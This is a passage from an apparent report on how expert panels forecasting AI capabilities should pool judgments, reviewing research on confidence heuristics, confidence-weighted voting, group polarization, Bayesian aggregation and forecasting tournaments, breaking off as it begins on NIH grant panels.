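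## Experiments on confidence and who gets listened to

Even when panelists share all their facts, they have to decide how far to believe one another. If the biosecurity specialist says that amateurs nearly always fail at a particular laboratory step, the economist cannot quickly check the claim. But the economist can hear how sure the specialist sounds, and listeners rely heavily on that.

### Why listeners follow confidence

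The "confidence heuristic" is the habit of judging how reliable information is by how confidently someone expresses it. The listener needs no knowledge of the subject, and the heuristic works when speakers can sense how much they know. For example, people usually know whether they have looked up the population of Madagascar or are guessing. Koriat (2015) reports that on a given question, the more confident members of a group tend to be more accurate. According to *Does interaction matter?*, always choosing the more confident of two people's answers, without any discussion, can produce better decisions than either person makes alone.

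Relying on confidence backfires on questions that mislead most people. Many people who think Sydney is the capital of Australia are sure of it, while someone who answers Canberra may hesitate. In *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2026) describe experiments by Koriat in which pairs kept relying on confidence when it was misleading, and so did worse than individuals. They also cite evidence that confidence indicates how likely people are to repeat an answer, not how likely the answer is to be right. An expert who has held the same view of AI for ten years may sound sure for that reason alone.

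### What predicted whether 969 discussions helped

If groups follow their most confident members, discussion should help when those members are also the most accurate. Silver, Mellers and Tetlock tested this in *Wise teamwork* with two laboratory studies in which 211 teams held 969 face-to-face discussions about quantities such as distances, historical dates and stock prices.

Silver and Mellers described the procedure in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton. Participants gave up their phones, typed in their own estimate of a quantity such as the diameter of Neptune, and rated their confidence in that estimate. They then turned their chairs around, talked in small groups for two or three minutes, and turned back to enter a new estimate. They did not have to agree. The researchers compared the average new estimate with the average first estimate.

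They then calculated how closely confidence matched accuracy within each group before the discussion. This form of group calibration depends on who is confident, not on how confident the group is overall. To illustrate the difference, suppose the four people from the earlier example, who estimated a quantity of 100, rate their confidence out of 10.

| Member | Estimate | Distance from the truth | Confidence in a well-calibrated group | Confidence in a badly calibrated group |
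|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 90 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Carol | 140 | 40 | 6 | 4 |
| Ann | 40 | 60 | 4 | 6 |
| Dan | 170 | 70 | 2 | 8 |

The two groups have the same estimates, with a mean of 110, and the same average confidence. If each person's influence is proportional to their confidence, the well-calibrated group's mean moves to 103, and its squared error falls from 100 to 9. The badly calibrated group's mean moves to 117, and its squared error rises to 289.

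The real discussions followed this pattern. Groups whose more accurate members were also more confident beforehand were more likely to improve, even after the researchers controlled for how much each group knew at the start. Groups also did better when their members could identify the most knowledgeable person among them. But the studies compared groups that already differed in these ways, so they are stronger evidence that calibration predicts improvement than that raising calibration would cause it.

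Participants were poor judges of whether discussion had helped. Groups became more confident about 90 percent of the time, but their average estimate became more accurate only about 55 to 60 percent of the time. So in at least 30 of every 100 discussions, confidence rose without a gain in accuracy. Silver and Mellers tentatively call this the illusion of effective discussion. If the office's specialists leave their meeting convinced that it was worthwhile, their conviction is almost no evidence that the meeting helped.

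### Pairs who share their confidence

Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, examined the same process in pairs, using a visual task that let the researchers control each person's ability. Participants saw two brief displays, each with six striped patches, and privately chose whether the first or second contained a patch with slightly higher contrast. If the partners disagreed, they talked until they agreed on an answer.

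Bahrami and colleagues measured each person's sensitivity, which is higher the smaller the differences in contrast that the person can detect. In the model that fitted their results best, partners share only how confident they feel, and the pair's sensitivity is:

(first member's sensitivity + second member's sensitivity) / √2

The table compares this with an ideal pair whose members also convey how reliable their eyesight is on the task. The better member's sensitivity is set at 1.

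| Weaker member | Pair sharing confidence | Ideal pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| 0.40 | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 1.03 |

In the model, a pair does worse than its better member when the weaker one has less than about 41 percent of the better one's sensitivity. This happens because a person's confidence combines the strength of an impression with its reliability, and a listener cannot separate the two. If one partner's perception is four times as noisy as the other's, the pair should give that partner's impression one sixteenth as much weight as the other's, but in the model the pair gives it a quarter as much.

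The experiments supported these predictions. Fifteen pairs with similar sensitivity outperformed their better members. In a second experiment, Bahrami and colleagues secretly added visual noise to one or both partners' displays on random trials. Pairs still outperformed their better members when both partners had equal noise, but showed no reliable advantage when only one had it. When the weaker partner's sensitivity was below 40 percent of the other's, the pair usually did worse than its better member.

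The better member is a demanding baseline, however. In the model, partners who settled each disagreement by tossing a coin would have a sensitivity equal to the average of their individual sensitivities. A pair that shares confidence always does better than that, no matter how unequal its members are.

Two further experiments tested what the gain depended on. When partners could announce only their choices, the pair did no better than its better member, even though both partners learned the correct answer after each trial. When partners could talk but never learned the correct answer, the pair still outperformed its better member. This is encouraging for forecasting panels, which also have to work without knowing the answers. But people can sense directly how clearly they saw a patch, and forecasters have no comparable way to judge their predictions for 2035.

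### When one partner keeps being wrong

In *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2012), pairs who talked did worse than their better members, even though the experiment made it easy to learn which partner to discount. The same partner got the noisy display on all 128 trials, and after each trial the screen showed whether each partner and the pair had been right.

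Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, measured how much weight partners gave each other's opinions in Denmark, Iran and China. In all three countries, people gave their partner's opinion nearly the same weight as their own, however much they differed in ability. They still did this when explicit feedback showed the difference and when they could earn money for accurate joint decisions. Bang and Frith suggest that treating everyone as equal may help people avoid conflict or share responsibility for hard decisions.

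These experiments give little reason to expect that a few exposed errors would greatly reduce a panelist's influence. Repeated feedback on a simple task did not lead partners to change how much weight they gave each other's opinions, so a panel that learns of an old forecasting mistake may not do so either. The experiments do not directly test what happens to a boastful panelist whose claims turn out to be false, because the weaker partners were not necessarily overconfident.

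In the 2012 experiments, other unequal pairs shared their confidence on a five-step scale instead of talking. They did no worse than their better members, and significantly better than the unequal pairs who talked. However, when partners had equally good displays, talking worked best, and adding the scale to the conversation reduced the gain. A rating scale is therefore most useful when a panel suspects large differences in ability.

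Making private decisions before a discussion can also affect who gets listened to. *Social influence protects collective decision making from equality bias* reports experiments in which the same pairs did a visual search task both with and without private decisions before negotiating a joint one. They gave the less reliable partner too much weight when they decided privately first, but when they negotiated straight away, the more reliable partner dominated and the pair performed better. Perhaps people who have already committed to an answer feel entitled to an equal say. This result conflicts with Minson, Mueller and Larrick's finding that pairs estimating quantities did much worse without separate first estimates. In a visual search, the partner who spots the target can speak up at once, whereas on a numerical question the first number mentioned can bias everyone. Forecasts are more like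 the numerical questions, so the office should still collect private estimates first.

### Confident people and quiet people

Blanchard and colleagues describe trait confidence as a stable tendency to express high or low confidence across different tasks. It is related to cognitive ability but distinct from it. A partner who is always more confident may dominate joint decisions without being more likely to be right.

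Partners can partly correct for this by matching their confidence ratings more closely over repeated decisions, which makes it easier to see who is surer than usual. Earlier work that Blanchard and colleagues review found that this matching helped most when partners had similar ability. The less confident partner typically raises their ratings more than the other lowers theirs, which could leave the pair too confident.

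Blanchard and colleagues then tested 105 pairs of people, chosen for high or low trait confidence, on general-knowledge questions. Pairs with at least one highly confident person improved more when they talked than when they only saw each other's answers and confidence ratings. Pairs of two unconfident people improved equally in both conditions. A panel with mixed confidence levels may therefore gain from having members explain their answers, because others can't tell from a rating of "90 percent" whether the person who gave it is that confident about everything.

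Confidence also affects who speaks. Most of the trainee doctors interviewed for *Medical residents' perceptions of group biases in medical decision making* said that inexperience or lack of confidence kept them from speaking up when senior colleagues led a decision. On an AI panel, a junior researcher who has recently run the relevant tests might likewise defer to a famous professor who has not.

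Status and confidence can reinforce each other. Discussion can make a group overconfident, especially when its most confident members have the most influence, according to *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017), which cites 2012 research by Anderson and colleagues. Groups also tend to overrate themselves. Collins describes a 1989 study by Sniezek and Henry in which 98 percent of participants thought their group's judgments were among the more accurate half. *Collaboration Can Breed Overconfidence*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that pairs in one study would have been significantly more accurate if they had yielded to outside input.

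### Weighting votes by confidence

An office can also skip the conversation and weight each vote by the voter's confidence. Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021), in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, explain the best way to do this for yes-or-no questions when people judge independently and know how likely they are to be right. If *c* is a person's probability of being right, the weight of their vote is:

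weight = ln(*c* / (1 − *c*))

The fraction is the odds that the person is right, and ln is the natural logarithm. Someone at 0.5 is guessing and gets a weight of zero.

Suppose the three specialists vote on whether AI systems will be able to coach a novice through a difficult laboratory procedure within five years. The machine-learning researcher votes "yes" with confidence 0.9. The biosecurity specialist and the economist each vote "no" with confidence 0.6. The researcher's vote has a weight of 2.20 and the other two have weights of 0.41 each, so "yes" wins despite having only one vote.

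The logarithm just turns multiplication into addition. The researcher's odds of being right are 9 to 1 and each opponent's are 1.5 to 1. Dividing 9 by 1.5 once for each of the two opponents gives odds of 4 to 1, so the panel should consider "yes" 80 percent likely.

This result depends on the researcher's confidence of 0.9 being accurate. If people who speak with that much confidence are right only 65 percent of the time, the researcher's proper weight is 0.62, and the group should side with the other two.

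| Assumption | Weight for "yes" | Weight for "no" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's confidence is accurate | 2.20 | 0.81 | Yes, 80% likely |
| The researcher is really right 65% of the time | 0.62 | 0.81 | No, 55% likely |
| The same, but both opponents rely on one report | 0.62 | 0.41 | Yes, 55% likely |

The researcher should outvote the other two only if the researcher's true rate is above about 69 percent. The last row covers the case where the opponents' votes are one piece of evidence that the panel has counted twice. Meyen and colleagues give a similar example, in which several radiologists examine the same X-ray and its quality affects all their judgments.

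The formula is also very sensitive to claims of near-certainty. One person who reports a confidence of 0.99 outweighs eleven who report 0.6, and one who reports 1.0 has infinite weight. An office that uses the formula would need to cap the confidence it accepts.

An office also should not apply the rule directly to forecasts of rare events, because the rule assumes that both answers were equally likely before anyone looked at the evidence. If three specialists each put the chance of a disaster at 5 percent, adding up their log odds would give about 0.015 percent. That is far too low, because each 5 percent already reflects the knowledge that such disasters are rare, and the sum counts that knowledge three times.

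Meyen and colleagues tested whether real groups follow the rule by having seven groups of three students judge whether a coin was fair or biased. Each student saw a different rapid sequence of red and blue disks representing tosses of the same coin, voted privately, rated their confidence and then discussed the answer. The groups were about as accurate as the weighting rule, and both were more accurate than a plain majority vote. But the groups weighted their members somewhat too equally and were less confident than they should have been under the rule. The experiment was small, with only 21 participants, and it suited the rule unusually well because each student had independent evidence and people are known to be well calibrated on this task.

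### How well forecasters know their own accuracy

Some people are well calibrated outside the laboratory. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) lists weather forecasters, bridge players and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) as rare examples, and describes calibration as a skill built through habit, feedback and repetition.

The most extensive evidence comes from Moore and colleagues, who analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people in a three-year tournament on world politics. On average, forecasters gave the outcome they considered most likely a probability of 65.4 percent, and that outcome occurred 63.3 percent of the time. An hour of training in probability cut overconfidence from 4.3 to 2.0 percentage points among people working alone, and from 2.8 to 0.7 among people in online teams.

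Extreme confidence was less reliable. When forecasters said they were absolutely certain, they were right only 84 percent of the time. The voting rule would give infinite weight to a judgment that was certain to be right, but that accuracy justifies a weight of only 1.66.

People who rated themselves as more expert on a question were not reliably more accurate or better calibrated. Forecasters with two or three years in the tournament were also no better calibrated than those with one. An office therefore should not give a panelist's probability extra weight just because the panelist claims expertise or has made forecasts for years.

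These forecasters also had advantages that a panel on 2035 lacks. Their questions had clear answers and stayed open for an average of 114 days, and they regularly saw their scores. Moore and colleagues contrast them with the political experts in Tetlock's 2005 study, who were persistently overconfident and no more accurate than people forecasting outside their own specialty. Tetlock's experts had no training in probability, no rewards for accuracy and, perhaps most importantly, no prompt and clear feedback. A panelist who forecasts distant developments in AI is in much the same position.

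### Confidence within and beyond a field

Tetlock's result is consistent with specialists knowing things that others don't. The biosecurity specialist may have watched many trainees attempt the laboratory step and seen most of them fail. This feedback gives the others a good reason to trust the specialist's confidence about what happens now. A forecast of what novices will manage with AI's help in 2035 has had no such test, even though it concerns the specialist's own field. If the specialist then predicts how quickly AI systems will improve, neither training nor experience supports the prediction, yet the specialist may sound equally confident about all three claims.

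Listeners from other fields will struggle to hear the difference. *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* cites numerous studies in which the same expression of confidence, in words or numbers, meant very different things for different people. Blanchard and colleagues describe Pescetelli and Yeung's argument that profession influences how confident people generally sound. Suppose the researcher comes from a field where people state bold predictions, and the biosecurity specialist from one where people hedge. The researcher could then be right 65% of the time when stating 0.9, and the specialist 80% of the time when stating 0.6. On the question about coaching novices, the weights would be 0.62 for "yes" and 1.79 for "no" (1.39 from the specialist and 0.41 from the economist), so the panel would have been wrong by a wide margin to follow the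 more confident speaker.

None of these experiments compared professions, so they are no basis for assuming that machine-learning researchers are overconfident or that biologists are too cautious. Silver suggests that employers add questions about confidence to the tests they give job candidates. The office could similarly give its panelists short questions from their own and each other's fields, and ask how confident they are in each answer. Twenty questions would be enough to reveal a large gap between confidence and accuracy. Someone who claims 90 percent confidence but has a true rate of 65 percent would get 18 or more right in only about one in 80 such tests.

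Such a test would show how loosely a panelist uses the word "certain", but it would be weaker evidence of how accurate the panelist's forecasts for 2035 are. In Becker, Brackbill and Centola's network experiments, accuracy on one type of question hardly predicted accuracy on another. A person's general level of confidence is more stable across tasks, so a panelist who exaggerates their certainty on the test will probably do so in the meeting too.

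Discussing other questions first may also help panelists judge their own competence. *Group Discussions Improve Competence Calibration* found that people's ratings of their own competence usually matched their accuracy poorly, and that weighting estimates by those ratings did worse than simple averaging. After people discussed unrelated problems in a group, their ratings became more realistic and the weighted estimates more accurate. The office should therefore give panelists' estimates equal weight unless it has evidence that the panelists are well calibrated.

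During the meeting, a chair could use three pieces of advice that Mellers and Silver were still testing when they gave their interview. They advise that each member think of at least one reason their own estimate might be wrong, that everyone, including the quietest person, give an estimate and the reasons for it, and that members change their estimates only if they trust the reasons they have heard. The last piece of advice is the hardest to follow across fields, since an economist may have no basis for judging an argument about laboratory technique. The chair could ask the specialist how they know: how many attempts they have seen, how many failed, and whether anyone in those attempts had help from an AI system. An economist can assess the answers without knowing any biology.

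## Experiments and deliberative polls on group polarization

Discussion usually moves a group's average opinion further in the direction its members already leaned. This effect, called group polarization, can happen even if nobody dominates the conversation, so a panel's answer may depend partly on the initial views of the people its organizers happened to invite.

### Three changes that people call polarization

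In ordinary speech, a polarized group has split into opposing camps. In the psychological sense, its members may all be on the same side. Suppose four people rate a proposal from −5 (strongly against) to +5 (strongly in favour). Discussion could change their ratings in any of these ways:

| | Ratings | Mean | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | −2, 0, +2, +4 | +1 | 5 |
| Group polarization | −1, +1, +3, +5 | +2 | 5 |
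| Members become alike | 0, +1, +1, +2 | +1 | 0.5 |
| Two camps drift apart | −4, −1, +4, +5 | +1 | 13.5 |

Real discussions often both reduce the variance of participants' opinions and move the mean towards the nearer end of the scale, so *Deliberative Distortions* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022) treats the two changes separately.

A group can polarize even if none of its members becomes more extreme. Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude (1973), in *Group-Induced Extremization*, give the example of four people at +5, +2, +1 and −2, with a mean of 1.5. If only the dissenter moves, from −2 to 0, the mean rises to 2, but the members' average distance from the neutral point falls from 2.5 to 2. Lamm and colleagues reviewed ten studies and argued that much of the polarization effect consists of minorities joining majorities. In one set of data they reviewed, on estimates of how likely various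 events were, discussion made the groups' averages more extreme but not the individuals' estimates.

"More extreme" is harder to define for a forecast than for an attitude. The middle of an attitude scale is neutral, but 50 percent is not a neutral estimate of a rare disaster. A panel that starts at 10 percent leans towards "no" if the neutral point is 50 percent, but towards alarm if the neutral point is 1 percent. If its members mostly exchange reasons why the risk is higher than outsiders think, their estimate will probably rise.

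### From the risky shift to polarization

*A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk* (Stoner, 1961), the MIT master's thesis that began this research, found that groups that discussed hypothetical dilemmas accepted more risk than their members had accepted alone. Psychologists named this the risky shift. *The Roles of Information, Discussion, and Consensus in Group Risk Taking* (Wallach and Kogan, 1964) tested its cause with 360 students in groups of five. Groups that discussed the dilemmas moved substantially towards risk, whether or not they had to agree. Groups that had to agree without discussion ended up near their members' average, so learning the others' positions was not enough to produce the shift.

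The name "risky shift" proved too narrow, because discussion does not always move groups towards risk. In a 1971 experiment that Lamm and colleagues review, groups made choices on a scale from 1 (risk) to 7 (caution). On dilemmas where people already preferred risk, the average fell from 2.42 to 1.67 after discussion. Where they preferred caution, it rose from 5.27 to 5.45, but only the shift towards risk was statistically reliable.

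Moscovici and Zavalloni found a similar pattern in political opinions in 1969. French students rated statements about President de Gaulle and about Americans from −3 to +3, first alone and then as a group. Their average rating of de Gaulle rose from 0.90 to 1.18, and their average rating of Americans fell from −0.61 to −1.09. The shifts lasted when the students answered alone again, but they were modest, at no more than half a point on a seven-point scale.

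Dodoiu, Leenders and van Dijk (2016), in *A meta-analysis of whether groups make more risky or more cautious decisions*, combined 126 effect sizes from 33 articles and found an overall shift towards risk. But the shift depended on whether the task favoured risk or caution, how much members knew about one another's preferences, the culture, and how much the decision affected them. So the overall shift may partly reflect the tasks researchers chose.

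### New arguments or comparison with others

One explanation is Burnstein and Vinokur's persuasive arguments theory. People who lean one way know more or stronger arguments for that side, and they bring those arguments to the discussion. Each member hears some new ones and moves further in the same direction. The rival explanation, social comparison, is that people like to hold the admired view at least as firmly as their peers do, so they move further once they discover that the others share it.

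In a 1971 experiment by Myers and Bishop, 76 percent of the arguments favoured the side that was already dominant, and shifts in opinion tended to be larger where the arguments were more lopsided. This doesn't establish whether the arguments or the desire to fit in caused the shifts, because people who want to fit in may also choose arguments that favour the dominant side.

Social comparison theory and persuasive arguments theory predict the same shift when everyone in a group leans the same way. Vinokur and Burnstein tested them against each other in *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, which reports two experiments with 455 students. Each group contained two opposing camps of similar size. Social comparison theory implied that the camps would move apart, while persuasive arguments theory implied that they would move closer because each would hear the other's arguments. The camps moved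 much closer together, and the mean of the whole group became more extreme, but by much less. The camps converged less on popular topics, presumably because people had already heard the arguments.

Lamm's later *A Review of Our Research on Group Polarization* summarizes eleven experiments, including work on probability estimates. Nearly all of them found polarization, and they supported persuasive arguments theory somewhat more than its rival. *Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment* (2020) criticizes both theories for predicting polarization in every like-minded group, regardless of how opinions are spread within it.

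One side's arguments can also be more persuasive regardless of where the group starts. *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members in total. When juries awarded damages in dollars, their awards were systematically above their median juror's initial figure. When they rated how severe the punishment should be, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones, consistent with group polarization. The paper's explanation is that arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. Discussion also made the dollar awards more erratic.

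Like dollar awards, forecasts of the year in which AI will reach some ability have no upper limit. Panelists could argue well for an early date by citing a striking demonstration, or for a late date by citing a long list of failed predictions, so either side could have an advantage in the debate.

### Like-minded groups and deliberative polls

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports a clear case of polarization. The researchers brought together 63 citizens of Colorado to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. People from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and people from conservative Colorado Springs met in separate groups. On all three issues the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. Opinions within the groups became more alike, and the gap between the two cities widened. Even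 anonymous answers became more extreme, so people were not just saying what their group wanted to hear.

Deliberative polls, a format developed by political scientist James Fishkin, usually do not make groups more extreme. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing papers. Participants then discuss the issue in small moderated groups, question experts in a joint session and answer the survey again. Luskin and colleagues analysed 21 of these polls. Groups moved towards the middle more often than towards the extremes, and their members' views became slightly but consistently more alike.

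The polls differ from the Colorado groups in membership, information and moderation, so comparing them cannot show which of these matters. Laboratory experiments by Grönlund and colleagues and by Strandberg and colleagues help to separate these factors. *Effects of controversial contexts on opinion changes through discussion* (Souma, Shibata and colleagues, 2026) reports that in those experiments, having rules for deliberation mattered more than whether members initially agreed. Persuasive arguments theory suggests why. A briefing paper can supply arguments that nobody in a like-minded group would have raised, and rules can make members consider them.

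Souma and colleagues also ran their own experiment, about the disposal of soil that the Japanese government removed after the Fukushima nuclear accident. By law, the government must dispose of the soil outside Fukushima Prefecture by 2045. In 32 groups of four, 128 students discussed for 40 minutes whether to approve this. They had slides that experts had checked for balance, but no moderator. The researchers told half of the groups to win the argument, and members of these groups had plates in front of them showing their positions. They told the other half to weigh both sides and allowed them to choose a compromise.

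On a six-point scale, the groups' means moved an average of only 0.09 points towards the extremes, which is indistinguishable from zero. The standard deviation within groups fell by 0.30. The results look less uniform when sorted by the members' first votes:

| First votes | Number of groups | Average shift (positive = more extreme) |
|---|---|---|
| All four in favour | 8 | +0.66 |
| Three in favour, one against | 13 | +0.25 |
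| Two on each side | 7 | +0.11 |
| One in favour, three against | 3 | −1.00 |
| All four against | 1 | −3.25 |

Seven of the eight groups that unanimously favoured disposal outside Fukushima became more extreme, despite the balanced slides. The four groups that mostly or entirely opposed it became less extreme. Perhaps the slides, which explained the burden on Fukushima's residents, gave students better reasons to approve than to object. But four groups is a small sample, and the last result is odd because that group decided against disposal. Its members' votes and ratings may not have matched.

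Telling groups to compete or cooperate made no detectable difference to how far opinions shifted. This is a weak test, because students under both instructions said they had weighed the two sides to a similar extent, and 81 percent had known none of the basic facts about the soil beforehand. Specialists who have defended a position for years might react more strongly to an instruction to win. Students in the cooperative groups did rate their decisions higher (5.59 out of 7, against 4.75), which is a reason to expect a more pleasant meeting but not a more accurate estimate.

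### When a more extreme estimate is correct

None of these results shows that polarization is an error, since there is no correct amount to admire de Gaulle. In forecasting, moving to a more extreme estimate is sometimes the correct response to the evidence.

Suppose the machine-learning researcher and the biosecurity specialist agree that, before seeing any particular evidence, there is a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that AI can coach a novice through some laboratory procedure. The researcher has test results that are four times as likely if AI can do this as if it cannot. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the odds by four, so they become 4 to 4, or 50 percent. The specialist has watched novices use AI in a training laboratory. This evidence is independent of the researcher's and equally strong, so the specialist also answers 50 percent.

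The two specialists' estimates average 50 percent. Someone with both pieces of evidence would multiply the original odds of 1 to 4 by 16 and get 16 to 4, or 80 percent. After talking, each specialist should therefore be more confident than either was before.

The table repeats the calculation for other starting points.

| Chance before any evidence | Each specialist alone | Both pieces of evidence |
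|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 94% |
| 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 13.9% |

The correct shift is away from the starting point rather than from 50 percent. In the last row, a formula that pushed the average further below 50 percent would move it the wrong way.

The estimate should move less if the specialists have some evidence in common. If half of each specialist's evidence were common to both (a shared factor of two and a private factor of two each), the odds would rise eightfold, from 1:4 to 2:1, or 67 percent.

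People can also move their estimates too far by counting the same evidence again each time they hear it. Suppose the two specialists have correctly reached 80 percent. If each then treats the other's 80 percent as new evidence and multiplies the odds by another 16, both reach 98 percent without having learned anything. *Bayesian Heuristics for Group Decisions* (2016) models people who ignore the history of their exchanges in this way, and finds that repeated interaction makes them overconfident and more extreme.

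A group's initial lean deserves some trust. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) points out that if a claim is true, strong evidence for it is more likely to exist than equally strong evidence against it. If members' first opinions come from fair samples of the evidence, pooling those samples should usually move the group further in the right direction. But people who choose what to read based on what they already believe do not have fair samples.

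*Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) shows that people with views on several issues can reason correctly and still move further apart after learning the same fact. Suppose one panelist gives each of two claims a 60 percent chance, another gives each 40 percent, and both treat the claims as independent. They then learn that the claims are either both true or both false. The first panelist had given a 36 percent chance that both were true and a 16 percent chance that both were false, so the probability of each claim rises to 36/52, or 69 percent. By the same calculation, the second panelist's probability for each claim falls to 31 percent.

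### Panels from one school of thought and from several

The Colorado results suggest that if an office recruited its whole panel from one school of thought about AI, discussion would move the panel's average further in that school's direction and make the members' views more alike. Some of that movement could be justified, because even like-minded people have separate experiences. But members of one school have probably read much of the same work, so their independent evidence may support only a small shift. Sunstein (2009) adds that people who talk only among themselves can discredit what outsiders know, which removes a check on polarization. Two such panels from opposing schools could easily each look united but end up further apart than they began.

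A panel drawn evenly from several schools of thought should instead converge, as Vinokur and Burnstein's students did. Experts may converge less than students because they already know one another's standard arguments. They would gain more from sharing facts that the other schools have not heard, such as the biosecurity specialist's observations of novices.

An uneven panel is riskier. If three members belong to one school of thought and one to another, the dissenter may join the majority, and the panel's average would then depend on who was invited. Inviting similar numbers from each school would reduce this risk. An office that can only find experts from one school could commission a briefing paper from that school's critics and have a chair go through it with the panel.

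After the meeting, the office could ask everyone who changed their estimate which fact or argument was new to them. If they can only say that others agreed with them, the office should go back to the average of their first answers.

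## Records of working forecasting teams and expert committees

Most participants in the experiments described so far met once to answer some questions. Forecasting teams and expert committees make judgments together for months or years, and money or patients' care may depend on those judgments. Their records show how people behave in real work, but only some records include answers to check the judgments against.

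### A tournament with a score

In 2011 a US government agency, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, began a tournament in which five university-based research groups competed to forecast world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the winning group's methods. Over two years, the group's forecasters gave probabilities for 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 2012. They could revise a forecast until the question closed, and questions stayed open for 102 days on average.

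The tournament measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each possible outcome and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it didn't). A forecaster who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Scores range from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.5. Each forecast counted for every day it stood, so people who reached the right answer early did better than those who reached it late.

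The score rewards honesty. Someone who believes an event is 70 percent likely can expect a score of 0.42 by saying so, and a worse score of 0.60 by claiming to be certain it will happen.

### What working in a team added

In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people to work alone, to work alone but see the distribution of the crowd's forecasts, or to join a team of up to 25 that talked on a website. They also randomly gave some people 45 minutes of training in probability or in thinking through scenarios. The table shows first-year scores for people who had neither training.

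| | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, seeing the crowd's forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| In a team | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster would score 0.31 by assigning a probability of 61 percent to the correct answer, and 0.22 by assigning 67 percent. Teams were moderately but usefully better, though hardly better at all in the first week. Teammates sent each other news articles, which may explain why the gap widened later. News sharing can't fully explain the teams' advantage, because in the second year untrained teams led from the first week (0.38 against 0.46 for people working alone). The advantage also remained after the researchers adjusted for how early and how often people forecast.

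These scores are for individual members. As in the laboratory groups, they can improve just because members' forecasts move closer together, even if the average forecast, which an office would use, gets no better.

The team effect probably consists of more than members moving towards one another, because people who saw the crowd's forecasts could do that too, and they gained much less. This fits the laboratory finding that sharing reasons helps more than sharing numbers alone. But the teams also received extra instruction in keeping high standards of evidence, explaining forecasts and criticising one another constructively. They also saw a leader board that ranked the teams in their condition by their members' median score. The researchers chose the median over the mean to avoid conflict, presumably because one very poor forecaster has little effect on it. Payment did not depend on accuracy.

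Teams could also do worse than people working alone. One question asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20 percent, the usual rate for such events, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question and untrained people working alone scored 1.31, where lower is better. These scores correspond to forecasts of about 15 and 19 percent. One surprise doesn't show that the teams were overconfident, since events with a 15 percent chance should sometimes happen.

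### What the best teams wrote to each other

For the second year, the researchers put the first year's 60 best performers, the top 2 percent, in five teams of 12. These superforecasters scored 0.25 in the first week of a question and 0.07 in the last. They made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Such skilled and motivated people might have done just as well alone, so the raw scores don't show what the teams contributed.

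*What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) tested whether joining a top team improved accuracy by comparing people who had just qualified for an invitation with people who had just missed it. Near the cutoff, the two groups were almost equally accurate in the first year, so luck largely decided who got in. In the second year, the invited group was more accurate by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is good evidence that joining a top team helped. The comparison doesn't show whether the improvement came from better conversation, more information or the flattering title.

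In the same analysis, ordinary teams were only slightly more accurate than people working alone over the second and third years. Most of the impressive results came from the selected teams.

Horowitz and colleagues then examined the explanations that people posted with their forecasts. Members of top teams wrote more explanations, began with longer ones and kept writing them after the first. They also shared the work more evenly. The busiest member of a top team typically posted three to six times as much as the average member. In ordinary teams, the busiest member posted at least eight times the average on about half of the questions, which in a team of 15 is more than half of the team's explanations. Accuracy rose with the share of members who commented, up to about 40 percent of the team, even after controlling for training and top-team status.

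A computer analysis of which words occurred together in forecasters' explanations found one theme of crediting and following teammates, and others of sharing information and reasoning about probabilities. In top teams, forecasts were more accurate when an explanation combined teamwork with analysis. Following teammates without adding analysis brought no detectable benefit. This result is fragile because it concerns a few themes out of 45, appeared only in top teams, and was statistically borderline for the theme of reasoning about probabilities. More generally, nobody randomly assigned teams to write more or share the work, and forecasters who care more may both write more and forecast better.

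The forecasters were educated volunteers, nearly two thirds with some postgraduate training, but they were not specialists in international politics. They used pseudonyms and had no appointed leaders, so a famous professor would have had trouble using status to influence the others. The tournament is therefore much better evidence of what repeated practice and scorekeeping can do for capable generalists than of how groups of eminent specialists perform when they know one another's reputations.

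### Four panels and the same grant applications

Grant committees consist of specialists. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's largest funder of biomedical research, three reviewers read each application closely and score it from 1 (best) to 9. At the meeting, they announce their scores and the panel discusses the application. The three then announce their final scores, and everyone else votes privately. Nobody knows an application's true merit, but several panels can score the same application.

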